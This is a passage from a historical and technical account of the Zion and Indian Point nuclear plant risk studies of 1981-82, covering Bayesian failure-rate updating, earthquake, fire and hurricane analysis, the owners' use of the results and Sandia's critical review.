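Analysts usually know something about a component before they look at their own plant's records. Kaplan and Garrick sorted the evidence into general engineering knowledge, experience at similar plants, and experience at the plant itself. Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining them. If φ is the unknown frequency and E is the plant's record, then

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E).

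The analysts begin with a "prior" curve p(φ), based on general knowledge and other plants. They multiply its value at each possible frequency by the chance of seeing the plant's actual record if that frequency were true. They then divide by p(E) so that the total probability equals 1. The resulting curve gives more probability than the prior did to frequencies that fit the record well, and less to the others.

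For most components, the Zion team took its priors from the ranges in WASH-1400, which treated the ends of each range as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The team suspected that experts overrate their own knowledge, so it usually treated them as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead. This leaves the median unchanged but makes the curve much wider. WASH-1400 put the chance that a motor-operated valve fails on demand between 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000. If the curve is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), widening it this way doubles the mean, from 1.2 to 2.4 in 1,000. Reviewers later complained that the team had not done this for every range.

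The team then updated the priors with Zion's records. Berry and colleagues reproduced the resulting table, from which these examples come:

| Failure at Zion | Plant record | Generic estimate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-operated valve does not operate | 14 in 11,310 demands | 0.40% | 0.16% |
| Diesel generator does not start | 30 in about 1,700 demands | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pump does not start | 4 in 462 demands | 0.05% | 0.50% |
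| Check valve does not open | 0 in 6,960 demands | 0.010% | 0.004% |

The pumps that supply the steam generators when the main feedwater pumps stop had performed much worse at Zion than elsewhere, and their updated failure estimate is ten times the generic one. Updating with plant data can therefore produce results unfavorable to the owner. Berry and colleagues found that the team's choice of prior mattered little where Zion had a long record, but a great deal where it had little or no record.

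Large pipe breaks show what happens when there is almost nothing to update with. The Zion study gives the frequency of a large LOCA a mean of 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, about 1 in 1,060 years, and a variance of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. A gamma distribution makes the updating easy to follow. It has two parameters, a and b, with a mean of a/b and a variance of a/b². Matching the study's two figures gives

a = (9.4 × 10⁻⁴)² / (5.7 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.155

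b = (9.4 × 10⁻⁴) / (5.7 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 165 reactor-years.

This fit was made for this report and is not from the study. It gives the analysts' knowledge about as much weight as a record of 0.155 breaks in 165 reactor-years. Updating it means adding new breaks to a and new reactor-years to b. Ten more years without a break would give a mean of 0.155/175, or 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, only 6 percent lower than before, so Zion's owner would have learned almost nothing about large breaks from a decade of safe running. A single break in those ten years would raise the mean to 1.155/175, or 6.6 × 10⁻³, about seven times its original value.

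The mean and variance also do not determine the median. The fitted gamma curve has a median of about 1 in 23,000 years, while a lognormal curve with the same mean and variance has a median of about 1 in 2,900 years. The choice of curve can therefore change a "best estimate" by a factor of eight without contradicting any data.

### A small pipe break at Zion

The most likely route to a core melt in the Zion study begins with a small loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). Emergency pumps replace the lost water with water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the plant must switch to "recirculation cooling", in which pumps collect the water that has spilled into the containment, cool it and return it to the core. If that fails, the core eventually boils dry.

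The study put the mean frequency of small LOCAs at 3.54 × 10⁻² per year, or about one in 28 years of operation, and the mean chance that recirculation cooling fails at 4.55 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 2,200. The calculation also includes the chance that all three of the unit's main electrical circuits have power, which is so close to 1 that it makes no difference:

3.54 × 10⁻² × 4.55 × 10⁻⁴ × 1 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

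That is one core melt in about 62,000 reactor-years. The melt comes late because the tank has cooled the core for a while. Since the fans also still work, the analysts placed the sequence in state SLF. Berry and colleagues examined both figures and agreed with the result.

Most of the work went into the second factor, which the analysts built up from failures of pumps, valves and people. They included people because long-term cooling in every Zion event tree needs at least one correct action by an operator. They took human error rates from an NRC handbook and treated its bounds as the 10th and 90th percentiles, which widened the ranges less than they had widened those for equipment. According to Lentine, they did this because the handbook already allowed for how little anyone knew about human error.

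### Earthquakes

A strong earthquake shakes every pump, pipe and wall at once, so the analysts could not treat failures as independent and multiply their probabilities. At Zion, according to Klopp, they combined a hazard curve with fragility curves. A hazard curve shows how often the ground at the site shakes harder than a given acceleration. A fragility curve shows the chance that a particular wall or pump fails at that acceleration. For each strength of shaking, the analysts multiplied its frequency by the chance of failure, then added the products.

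The following numbers are invented. Engineers measure the shaking in g, the acceleration of gravity.

| Peak ground acceleration | Frequency per year | Chance that the equipment fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 g | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| Above 0.5 g | 1 in 200,000 | 0.8 | 0.000004 |
| Total | | | 0.00001 |

Ninety percent of the total comes from shaking above 0.3 g, which happens only about once in 18,000 years. No site's records go back nearly that far, so the total depends heavily on how an analyst extends the hazard curve. The Zion team set an upper limit on the effective acceleration. In this example, a limit of 0.5 g would cut the total by more than a third.

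Logical formulas then showed which combinations of failures would melt the core. In the main earthquake sequence at Zion, the shaking cuts off outside power and breaks the service water pumps. The diesel generators need that water for cooling, so they also stop, leaving the plant without alternating current. The seals around the shafts of the main reactor pumps then lose cooling and leak, and the emergency pumps have no power to replace the lost water. The containment sprays and fans don't work either. The study estimated the frequency of this sequence at 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, about a third of that for the small pipe break, but the earthquake sequence leaves the containment in far worse condition.

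An earthquake can also crack the containment directly, so the plant matrix and the containment matrix cannot be treated separately. The Zion analysts modified the matrices to account for this. One of Indian Point's release categories consists of accidents in which an earthquake makes the containment fail.

### Fires and other external events

A fire, like an earthquake, can disable several systems at once, but where it starts matters much more. An analyst needs to know how often fires start in a room, how likely one is to reach the important cables before somebody puts it out, and which systems those cables serve. GAO gave an example from a recent PRA that it did not name. Fires in an electrical tunnel and a switchgear room could make the main pumps' seals leak and also burn the power cables of the injection pumps, the containment sprays and the fan coolers. The plant would lose water from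 the reactor, along with the means to replace it and protect the containment.

Because a fire's location matters so much, an analyst who skips a room may miss the worst fire in the plant. The Zion team calculated fire risk for only two areas, the auxiliary equipment room and the cable spreading room. It judged some other areas without calculation and, according to Berry and colleagues, did not address the rest. The finding that fires hardly mattered at Zion therefore deserves less trust than the small-LOCA figure.

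Assumptions about how fire causes damage can also lower the estimate. GAO's auditors found a PRA whose analysts had counted only damage from burning, not from hot gases, and had assumed that a fire would not confuse the operators.

The Indian Point analysts also considered floods, high winds, aircraft crashes, transport accidents and turbine blades that break off and fly into other equipment. The Zion team studied a similar list and decided that only earthquakes and fires needed extensive work.

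### Accidents that nobody had listed

Critics of WASH-1400 had argued that the number of possible accidents is infinite, so any list of them is incomplete and nobody should trust a total based on it. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding one more row to the table, an "other" category for every scenario that the analysts had not thought of. To estimate its probability, they reasoned that no accident in this category had ever happened, because any that had would already have its own row. The category's record is therefore zero events in all the years of operation so far, and Bayes' theorem can turn that record into an estimate, as it does for a valve that has never stuck. The Indian Point analysts included such a category in their accident frequencies and described it as one of the study's cautious features.

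This approach estimates the frequency of unlisted accidents, which other analysts left at zero, but there is little evidence to support the estimate. The Indian Point owners counted about 1,500 reactor-years of experience worldwide. If unlisted accidents happened once in 100 reactor-years, there would be almost no chance of getting through 1,500 without one. The chance would be 86 percent if they happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, and 98.5 percent if they happened once in 100,000. Experience could therefore rule out a very high frequency, but it could barely distinguish between once in 10,000 reactor-years and once in 100,000. The studies' important accidents lie roughly in that range, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

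A deeper flaw in Kaplan and Garrick's reasoning is that the "other" category has a clean record by definition, because analysts move an accident onto the list as soon as it happens. That record is therefore weak evidence of safety. Counting how often operating reactors had surprised the people who wrote the earlier lists would be more informative.

### What was new since WASH-1400

The two studies addressed the Lewis group's complaints that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had inadequate data and margins of error that were too narrow. Their analysts used the plants' own records, carried the uncertainty through every stage of the calculation, and presented the results as a family of curves. They also treated earthquakes and fires in far more detail than the 1975 study had. Their matrices made it easier to trace a result back to its causes, which the Indian Point owners listed among the improvements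 since 1975.

The containment analysis also changed considerably. The Zion team ran some of its own experiments on core melts and calculated the strength of the actual containment building. The new versions of CRAC, which modelled the spread of radioactive material, allowed for changes in wind direction as the cloud travelled and for evacuation along local roads.

The owners' studies took other parts from WASH-1400, the government's 1975 study, with little change, so in those parts they were not fully independent of it or of each other. Klopp wrote that the Zion study basically used WASH-1400's "source terms", the estimates of how much radioactive material escapes in each kind of release. The Indian Point study's release categories and its estimates of the harm from a given dose were also similar to those in WASH-1400.

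## What the studies reported and how the utilities used it, 1981 and 1982

The Zion and Indian Point studies shared a method and a lead contractor, but their core melt frequencies differed by up to a factor of nine. The Zion study, dated September 1981, has the lowest. Berry and colleagues, who later raised the figure, reproduced the study's own mean frequencies for four kinds of melt:

| Kind of core melt at Zion | Mean frequency per year | Share of total |
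|---|---|---|
| Late, with containment cooling | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
| Early, with containment cooling | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 29% |
| Early, without containment cooling | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 11% |
| Containment bypassed | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% |

They add up to 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or one core melt in about 19,000 years of operation. That is almost the same as the 1 in 20,000 that Rasmussen's team had estimated for Surry and Peach Bottom. Pipe breaks followed by a failure of recirculation cooling account for half of the total. Medium and large breaks contribute 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ each to that half, and small breaks contribute the rest.

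The accidents that threaten the public are mostly different ones. Klopp's article, preserved by the NRC, lists three that dominate the risk. Earthquakes rank first. Second is a rupture of the two closed valves in series between the reactor and the residual heat removal system. Third is a loss of all electric power combined with failure of the turbine-driven feedwater pump and the diesel-driven containment spray. The valve rupture causes only about 1 melt in 500, but it ranks second because it lets radioactive material bypass the containment. Small pipe breaks cause nearly a third of the melts but are not on the list because the fans keep cooling the containment.

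Klopp also wrote that the containment would survive more than 99 percent of the core melts considered. The analysts expected the molten core to settle into a bed of debris that water could cool, even after escaping the reactor vessel. But the 99 percent seems to cover only accidents that start inside the plant. Bypasses and melts without containment cooling make up 0.8 percent of those. Adding earthquakes raises their share to 11 percent. For melts caused by earthquakes, Klopp claimed only that the containment would hold for at least 12 to 14 hours.

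### The consultants' briefing

Commonwealth Edison had three consultants review the study: Rasmussen, Saul Levine of the consulting firm NUS, and Ian Wall of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body. They briefed NRC staff on 10 December 1981. According to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting of December 10, 1981* (1982), they called the study a major step forward from WASH-1400 and found its core melt frequencies comparable to those of other PRAs. They were hardly neutral, since they were working for the plant's owner and Rasmussen was judging a study that built on his own, WASH-1400.

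Even so, they recommended that the NRC staff examine in detail the containment, earthquake and fire analyses, the source terms, and how the analysts had assigned uncertainties. They thought the treatment of human error was essentially the same as in WASH-1400.

The consultants also put a rough ceiling on accidents that the analysts might have missed. They believed that cores melt less than once in 100 reactor-years, that the containment fails in about 1 melt in 100, and that early deaths follow between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of those failures:

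1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 per year,

or 1 in a million with the lower figure. The study's own estimates went down to about 1 in a billion, which the consultants thought reasonable "on the basis of what was taken into account". Their ceiling for what the study left out was therefore 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than its smallest numbers. A ceiling is not an estimate, and the missing accidents may have been far rarer than that. But the owner's own reviewers could not rule out that they mattered more than the ones in the study.

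Sabotage was one known omission from the study. Commonwealth Edison argued that probabilistic methods could not deal with sabotage and that its effects would resemble those of accidents the study already covered. The effects may be similar, but that does not account for how often sabotage might happen.

### Commonwealth Edison's case against new equipment

The company used the study to answer the NRC's request of December 1979. Klopp reported that a core ladle would not perceptibly reduce risk, since the debris would cool without one. He said a filtered vent, or a modified spray system doing the same job, would at best slightly reduce the already low risk. The company dropped hydrogen control from consideration because the analysts had found hydrogen did not seriously threaten the containment. Klopp concluded that Zion posed no undue risk by any available standard and that the NRC should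 stop singling it out.

These verdicts are only as reliable as the containment analysis. If the debris did not cool as predicted, a ladle might be worth having. If a containment fails half a day after an earthquake causes a melt, the cause is probably rising pressure, which is roughly what engineers design filtered vents to handle. The vent's low value therefore depended partly on how rare the analysts thought such earthquakes were.

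Klopp treated the prominence of earthquakes as a good sign. The earthquake would be at least three times as severe as the one Zion was designed for, and he reasoned that if such a rare event was the largest source of risk, ordinary failures must add very little. That reasoning depends on the analysts having found the important ordinary failures, because earthquakes would still have ranked first in the results if they had missed some.

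### Indian Point's results

The Power Authority of the State of New York and Consolidated Edison sent the NRC 50 copies of their study on 5 March 1982. Three days later Thomas Novak, an NRC official, told colleagues that the "long awaited" study had arrived, and that the agency was controlling its distribution because it was copyrighted. These are the main results, from the owners' public overview and from GAO:

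| Frequency per reactor-year | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt, mean | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Core melt, median | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Core melt, upper bound | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Any early death, median | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 83 million |
| Any early death, upper bound | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 or more latent cancer deaths, median | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 55,000 |
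| 100 or more latent cancer deaths, upper bound | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 8,000 |

Unit 2 is 2.5 times as likely to melt as unit 3 based on the means, and 4.4 times as likely based on the medians.

The owners' core melt estimates were much higher than the NRC's. In a quick study in 1980, an NRC task force had estimated 1 case of severe core damage per 100,000 reactor-years at Indian Point. The owners' longer study gave mean estimates of 48 per 100,000 at unit 2 and 19 at unit 3. The owners' team had studied fires and earthquakes in depth, which explains part of the gap, but pipe breaks and other loss-of-coolant accidents alone came to about 12 per 100,000 at unit 3.

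### Why the two units differed

GAO gives the causes of core melt as percentages. External events make up 82 percent at unit 2, while LOCAs make up 61 percent at unit 3. Multiplying the percentages by the mean frequencies shows where the difference lies:

| Core melts per 100,000 reactor-years | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 20 | 6 |
| Earthquakes | 14 | under "other" |
| Wind | 4 | under "other" |
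| LOCAs | 5 | 12 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

Unit 3's LOCAs were therefore more than twice as frequent as unit 2's, but they made up such a large share mainly because fires, earthquakes and wind added much less at unit 3.

GAO attributes part of the difference to the buildings. An earthquake was more likely to wreck unit 2's control room, and unit 2 also had soil packed against one side of its containment. At a meeting recorded in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1982), Sam Israel of the NRC staff explained that a very strong earthquake, probably around 1 g, could push the soil against the building and break it. The owners' study put the frequency of this accident at about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or roughly 1 in 800 of unit 2's core melts, but it is one of the most dangerous in the study because the containment fails before the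 core melts.

External events also explain much of the difference from Zion. The main earthquake sequence there was 25 times rarer than core melts caused by earthquakes at Indian Point 2, and the team had calculated fire risk for only two areas.

### The claim of 1 melt in 1,000

The owners' overview states that only about 1 core melt in 1,000 would lead to a release that could cause early deaths. For such a release, the containment must fail or be bypassed before most people can take shelter or leave. At unit 2, the main possible causes were an earthquake that breaks the containment and a rupture of the valves between the reactor and the residual heat removal system. Israel gave the valve rupture a frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a tenth of the WASH-1400 estimate, because the owners regularly tested many of the valves.

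Readers who tried to check the claim from the published medians would have got a different answer. At unit 2, dividing 17 million by 2,500 gives 1 melt in 6,800, and the same division for unit 3 gives 1 in 7,500. One reason is that a release that *could* kill somebody soon often would not, depending on the wind and the evacuation. The other is that medians do not divide in this way. Suppose a core melts once in 2,500 years, and analysts are 60 percent sure that 1 melt in 10,000 causes a large early release and 40 percent sure that 1 in 400 does. The mean chance is

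0.6 × 1/10,000 + 0.4 × 1/400 ≈ 1 in 940,

but the median is 1 in 10,000. Both numbers describe the same beliefs. The overview does not specify which kind of average its 1 in 1,000 is.

Some of the numbers behind the early-death estimates may also have been set by convention. GAO published a table of the leading accidents from a PRA it did not name, but the earthquake figure matches unit 2's. In that table, a melt after a loss of outside power has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the resulting early-death release has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁹. The ratio is exactly 1 in 10,000, the token value that the same contractor's team had given to unlikely containment failures at Zion.

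### Early deaths and cancer deaths

Cancer deaths were far more likely than early deaths. The best estimate was that an accident at unit 2 would eventually kill 1,000 or more people through cancer once in 10,000 years, with an upper bound of once in 2,400 years. Based on the medians, such an accident was 1,700 times as frequent as one that causes a single early death. Over a 40-year life, unit 2 had about 1 chance in 125 of an accident with at least 100 cancer deaths, or 1 in 35 at the upper bound.

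The two kinds of death differ so much because they result from different failures. The "less serious" releases GAO lists include one in which pressure builds slowly until it breaks the containment. This gives people time to get away, so few if any receive a lethal dose, but a small dose to millions of people can still cause many cancers. Fires and earthquakes, which can disable the containment's fans and sprays, accounted for most of unit 2's predicted melts.

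The owners printed all these figures, including the least favourable ones, in a short overview for general readers, but the overview emphasised early deaths. It introduces them first, as the most significant effect "in terms of near-term impact". A later passage lists what must happen "for any fatalities to result" and then gives the 1 in 1,000, which applies only to early deaths. The overview also reports that most core melts would be contained without a significant release, which is hard to reconcile with unit 2's cancer figures. Dividing the median frequency of accidents causing 100 or more cancer deaths by the median frequency of core melts suggests that half of the unit's melts would cause that many deaths. Dividing the upper bounds gives about 70 percent. Neither division is exact, but both support the same conclusion. At unit 3 both give about a fifth, which fits the statement better.

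The overview adds that at least 30,000 people within 50 miles die of cancer every year from other causes. This comparison shows how little the reactors added to one person's risk, but it does not make an accident with 1,000 deaths less serious. The owners also worried that studying very unlikely accidents in detail would make them seem more real and increase public fear. Klopp made the same complaint about readers of the Zion study.

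### What the owners changed

The letter of 5 March 1982 lists six changes at Indian Point that came out of the study:

- a test, at each refuelling, that the discs inside two residual heat removal valves are intact
- a similar test that the disc of a containment spray valve is still attached to its stem, which the owners already did for its twin
- clearer methods and records for testing the valves that release emergency water from the accumulators, which are pressurized tanks
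- regular checks that the right service water pumps are connected to essential equipment, and that a control room switch selects the same pumps
- a modification, new procedure or test to keep a single service water pump from overloading when it has to run alone after an accident
- at unit 2 only, new power connections so that each diesel generator supplies the main pump that brings its own fuel

Several of these deal with faults that operators might not notice until an emergency. A valve whose disc has come off its stem can show as closed in the control room while it is open, and if the neighbouring valve then ruptures, reactor water can escape past the containment. With the old connections at unit 2, the failure of one diesel generator could cut off the main fuel pump of another that was running properly. The search for shared weaknesses had found some, and the owners acted on them.

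The owners described the changes as cost-effective, and they look cheap, since they were mostly tests, procedures and some rewiring. None of the six was aimed at the fires, earthquakes and winds that accounted for 82 percent of unit 2's core melt frequency. One of the three earlier commitments in the same letter was to strengthen masonry walls around the station batteries. The owners told Denton that they were using the study's models to evaluate further safety features and would report on them soon.

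## Sandia's check of the Indian Point plant analysis, 1982

The NRC paid Sandia National Laboratories, in Albuquerque, to check the owners' core melt frequencies for Indian Point. Sandia's analysts had three and a half months and put about 20 person-months into their draft, *Review and Evaluation of the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982). It covers the plant analysis and external events but not the containment or the harm to the public. Hickman (1982), the supervisor who sent the draft to the NRC on 25 August, called its findings preliminary. NRC staff and the owners commented on it and met at Sandia in October, and Sandia issued its final report, NUREG/CR-2934, in December. By then the study team had redone parts of its analysis in response, and Sandia used the new versions.

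Israel, Hickman and colleagues summarised the final report for the Licensing Board in *Direct Testimony* (1983). Lawyers for the owners and for their opponents questioned them about it on 9 February 1983 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Official Transcript*, 1983).

Sandia's analysts read the owners' 12 volumes and compared them with what they knew from PRAs of other plants, rather than carrying out a second risk study. For failures that start inside the plant, they concentrated on 18 accident sequences ranked as important in the owners' study. They generally assumed that the study's piping layouts and other plant data were right, and they did not closely track errors that changed a frequency by less than about a factor of two. Reviewers working this way are well placed to catch mistakes in the accidents a study lists, but they find a missing accident only if one of them happens to think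 of it.

Israel and colleagues called the analysis of failures inside the plant state-of-the-art work by competent analysts. Sandia also praised the owners' team for using the plants' own records and for attempting to analyze external events, which most PRAs left out. But the documentation had wrong or incomplete references and inconsistent numbers, and the reviewers had to ask the authors what some of it meant.

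The draft roughly tripled the core melt frequency at both units. Adding up the individual accidents in the study and in the draft gives these figures:

| Core melts per 100,000 reactor-years | Unit 2, study | Unit 2, Sandia's draft | Unit 3, study | Unit 3, Sandia's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 20 | 45 | 6 | 24 |
| Earthquakes | 14 | 28 | under 1 | 2 |
| Hurricanes and tornadoes | 4 | 56 | under 1 | under 1 |
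| Failures inside the plant | 9 | 19 | 13 | 27 |
| Total | 48 | 148 | 19 | 53 |

### The missing pipe break

The owners' team had considered what would happen if the component cooling water pumps failed, but not what would happen if one of the system's larger pipes broke and the water ran out. Sandia worked through the second case using the study's own assumptions and the plant staff's estimates of how long each pump would last:

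- In the first 5 minutes, the system's 25,000 gallons drain away.
- Over the next 15 minutes, the three charging pumps, which also help cool the seals of the main reactor pumps, run one after another. Each fails after 5 minutes without cooling.
- Half an hour later, the seals fail and the reactor loses 1,200 gallons a minute.
- The three safety injection pumps start automatically to replace the lost water. They need the same cooling water, and they fail within 5 minutes.

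Unless somebody restores cooling within about an hour, the core melts. All the backups depended on one supply of water.

Operators at unit 2 could open valves to bring city water to the charging pumps, or later to the safety injection pumps. Sandia gave each attempt a 50 percent chance of failing. At unit 3, only the charging pumps could take city water, and somebody would first have to bolt in a section of pipe, all within about 20 minutes. Sandia put the chance of failure at 90 percent. With a pipe break once in about 6,700 years, the melt frequencies are

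unit 2: 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year

unit 3: 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.9 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

The unit 3 figure is nearly three-quarters of the study's total core melt frequency for that unit. GAO reports that Sandia considered the pipe break the leading cause of core melt there. In the draft, fires contributed more in total than the pipe break, but they were spread over several rooms.

All of the inputs are uncertain. Sandia took the break frequency from the study's piping data, and its analysts wrote that people generally regarded the estimation of pipe breaks as a "black art". Israel told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the data came from high-pressure pipes and probably overstated the danger in a low-pressure system. The 50 and 90 percent figures are judgments about what operators would do without clear instructions. Sandia suggested that the owners make it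 easier to recover from such a break, which would be sensible even if the true frequency were several times lower.

A Sandia analyst pointed out that the study's "other" category, meant for unlisted accidents, had too low a probability to allow for this pipe break.

Sandia found that the study had also omitted an accident in which a steam generator tube bursts and a safety valve on the steam side sticks open, letting reactor water escape past the containment. The final report gave the frequency of this accident as 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year at unit 2 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ at unit 3. NRC staff allowed for several tubes bursting together and used 2 × 10⁻⁶ for both units. The staff's figure hardly changes the core melt frequency, but it makes accidents that bypass the containment about five times as frequent as in the study. The operators would have some time to respond, since the plant's water supply would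 last 12 to 24 hours.

Neither team assessed pressurized thermal shock, in which sudden cooling cracks a reactor vessel that years of radiation have made brittle.

### Hurricanes, earthquakes and fires

Sandia's largest correction concerned hurricanes at unit 2, whose diesel generators and control room were in buildings with sheet-metal walls. A hurricane could cut off outside power, tear away the siding and let in enough rain to stop the diesels. The study estimated the frequency of this at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Sandia's draft estimated it at 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in about 1,900 years, which is nearly 20 times higher.

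Israel told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that a factor of two in the difference arose because Sandia's consultants assumed that any hurricane would cut off outside power. The remaining factor of about ten came mostly from a newer hazard curve, which showed strong hurricane winds reaching the area much more often. More than a third of the draft's total for unit 2 therefore depended on the choice between two wind curves.

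The owner of unit 2 responded by commissioning a closer study of the winds and the strength of the buildings. Meanwhile the NRC's Harold Denton asked for a warning whenever a hurricane of that size moved up the coast. If the reactor shut down some hours before the storm arrived, it might be cool enough to go many hours without power.

In the most important earthquake accident at unit 2, the turbine or superheater building would strike the control building, bring down its roof and leave nobody able to run the plant. The owners had averaged two estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur, one about ten times lower than the other. Sandia's consultant distrusted the lower estimate and dropped it. This nearly doubled the result, because the average was only about 55% of the higher estimate. NRC geologists agreed that the lower estimate assumed too weak an earthquake for the region.

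After seeing the roof problem at unit 2, the consultant checked the control room ceiling at unit 3 and found 50-pound panels that might fall on the operators. The draft raised the estimate for unit 3's main earthquake sequence about tenfold, but it was still much smaller than unit 2's. The owner of unit 2 did not dispute the factor of two and offered to put a bumper between the buildings. Sandia also examined the Ramapo fault, a suspected fault near the plants that the study had left out of its earthquake analysis, and found too little evidence to count it as active.

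The owners' team assumed that a fire damages only what lies in the flames and the hot gas rising directly from them. Sandia's analysts argued that hot gas would also collect under the ceiling, where it could short-circuit cables at temperatures too low to ignite them, so more equipment would fail in each fire. In the owners' study, one fire in unit 2's electrical tunnel left the containment fans running. With a layer of hot gas, the same fire would disable the fans too, so Sandia moved it to a much more dangerous category. Reviewers and owners were still arguing in November over which cables were vulnerable and how far below the ceiling the layer reached.

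Sandia otherwise thought well of the fire analysis. It found that the authors had identified all the critical areas and used the best data available, but had dismissed a control room fire without showing why.

Unit 2's owner proposed new power connections that would bypass the vulnerable rooms, and estimated that they would make core melts from fire about 20 times rarer. Steven Varga of the NRC staff said that the agency's recent fire rules would have required these changes anyway. The risk study sped them up, because the staff used it to get the owner to commit to the most important ones before restarting the reactor.

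### The modification that the owners put off

The study had counted some planned changes to the plants as complete. One of them would have helped in an accident where the control rods fail to shut down the reactor after an upset. During the review, Sandia's analysts learned that the owners meant to defer this change, so the study had credited the plants with equipment they would not have.

Sandia's draft raised the frequency of such melts at unit 2 nearly sixfold, from about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Sandia also questioned whether operators could cool the core by "feed and bleed", pumping water into the reactor while letting steam out through a relief valve. The plants had no emergency procedure for a failure to shut down and little or nothing written on feed and bleed. Sandia therefore put the chance of failure at 1 in 10, where the owners' team had used less than 1 in 100. The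 owners' team then redrew its event tree without the deferred change. According to GAO, the revised analysis put the frequency about 17 times higher than the original at unit 2 and 23 times higher at unit 3.

These ratios are large, but they multiply small frequencies. Seventeen times 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 2 percent of the final core melt frequency at unit 2. But this error has more to do with who paid for the study than the others do, because only the owners could promise a modification, have it counted and then postpone it. An outside analyst could have misjudged a hurricane just as easily.

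Another planned change mattered more. It would keep certain valves closed after a loss of outside power, so that one service water pump could cool the diesel generators. Without the change, cooling them would take two of the three pumps. Each diesel powers one of the pumps, so if two diesels failed to start, the third would overheat. Sandia calculated that without the change, the main types of core melt caused by a loss of outside power at unit 3 would be 12 to 15 times more frequent.

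### Human error

Sandia's team included Alan Swain, who had co-written the NRC handbook that supplied most of the study's human error rates. The reviewers objected less to the basic rates than to how the study used them. It often took a rate meant for one emergency and applied it to others in which the operators would have less time or face several problems at once. It also tended to assume that a second person would catch the first person's mistake.

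A diesel generator's control switch is one example. If a technician forgets to return it to automatic after a test, a warning tile in the control room stays lit. The study assumed a 75 percent chance that somebody would correct the mistake within an hour. According to the handbook, people rarely notice a tile that is already lit: an operator misses it 90 percent of the time on the first look of a shift and 95 percent of the time on each later look. Over 12 looks in 12 hours, the chance that everyone misses it is

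0.9 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.5.

A good checklist would improve those odds considerably, and the plant may have had one, but the study did not mention it. The study also argued that the high priority of restoring power would offset the effects of stress on the operators. The reviewer replied that research on stress did not support this.

Yet the same reviewer had the impression that the authors had deliberately tried to be cautious. Some of their error rates were far too high, so the mistakes did not all favour the owners. The most important human task in the study was switching the emergency pumps to recirculation cooling after a pipe break. Sandia thought the study overestimated the chance of failure after small breaks and underestimated it after medium and large ones. The missing explanations were harder to excuse, because a reviewer needs to know where a number came from to judge whether it is too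 high or too low.

### Where the study was too pessimistic

The largest correction in the owners' favour concerned small pipe breaks at unit 3, the biggest cause of core melt there according to the study. One high-pressure pump at the unit had failed in about 40 hours of test running, and the study based its failure rate on that record. Unit 2's pumps had run for about 600 hours without a failure. Sandia saw no reason to think that the pumps differed, so it combined the records. This cut the estimated frequency of late core melts that began with a small break from 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. In effect, Sandia replaced the study's leading cause of core melt at unit 3 with one that the study had omitted.

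The Indian Point study also gave no credit for the main feedwater system, which might still remove heat after a shutdown. It assumed that large pipe breaks were about 19 times as frequent as in WASH-1400, and medium breaks about 6 times. Sandia kept those frequencies. With the WASH-1400 values, its estimate would have been about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year lower at each unit. Israel and colleagues acknowledged that the frequencies might be too high, but the staff did not try to settle the question, because in most of these accidents the containment would still have cooling and little radioactive material would escape.

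The pump seals were a bigger source of uncertainty. The study assumed that they would leak 1,200 gallons a minute after half an hour without cooling. Sandia traced this assumption to a simple worst-case calculation in a Westinghouse memorandum. Another manufacturer's pump had gone 56 hours in a test without significant leakage. If Indian Point's seals held as well, the pipe break missing from the study would not lead to a core melt, and many of the fires would be far less dangerous. When Sandia recalculated its main accidents on that assumption, Unit 2's core melt frequency fell by a third, and Unit 3's fell to about 1 in 5,700 years, slightly below the owners' original estimate.

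### The totals

In January 1983 NRC staff gave the Licensing Board their own core melt frequencies, which they had built partly on Sandia's final report:

| Core melt frequency per reactor-year | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' study, mean | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Owners' study, upper bound | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Sandia's draft, August 1982 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 1,900 |
| NRC staff, January 1983 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

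The staff's estimates were about twice the owners' mean at unit 2 and three and a half times the mean at unit 3. The staff's best estimate equalled the owners' upper bound at unit 2 and exceeded it at unit 3.

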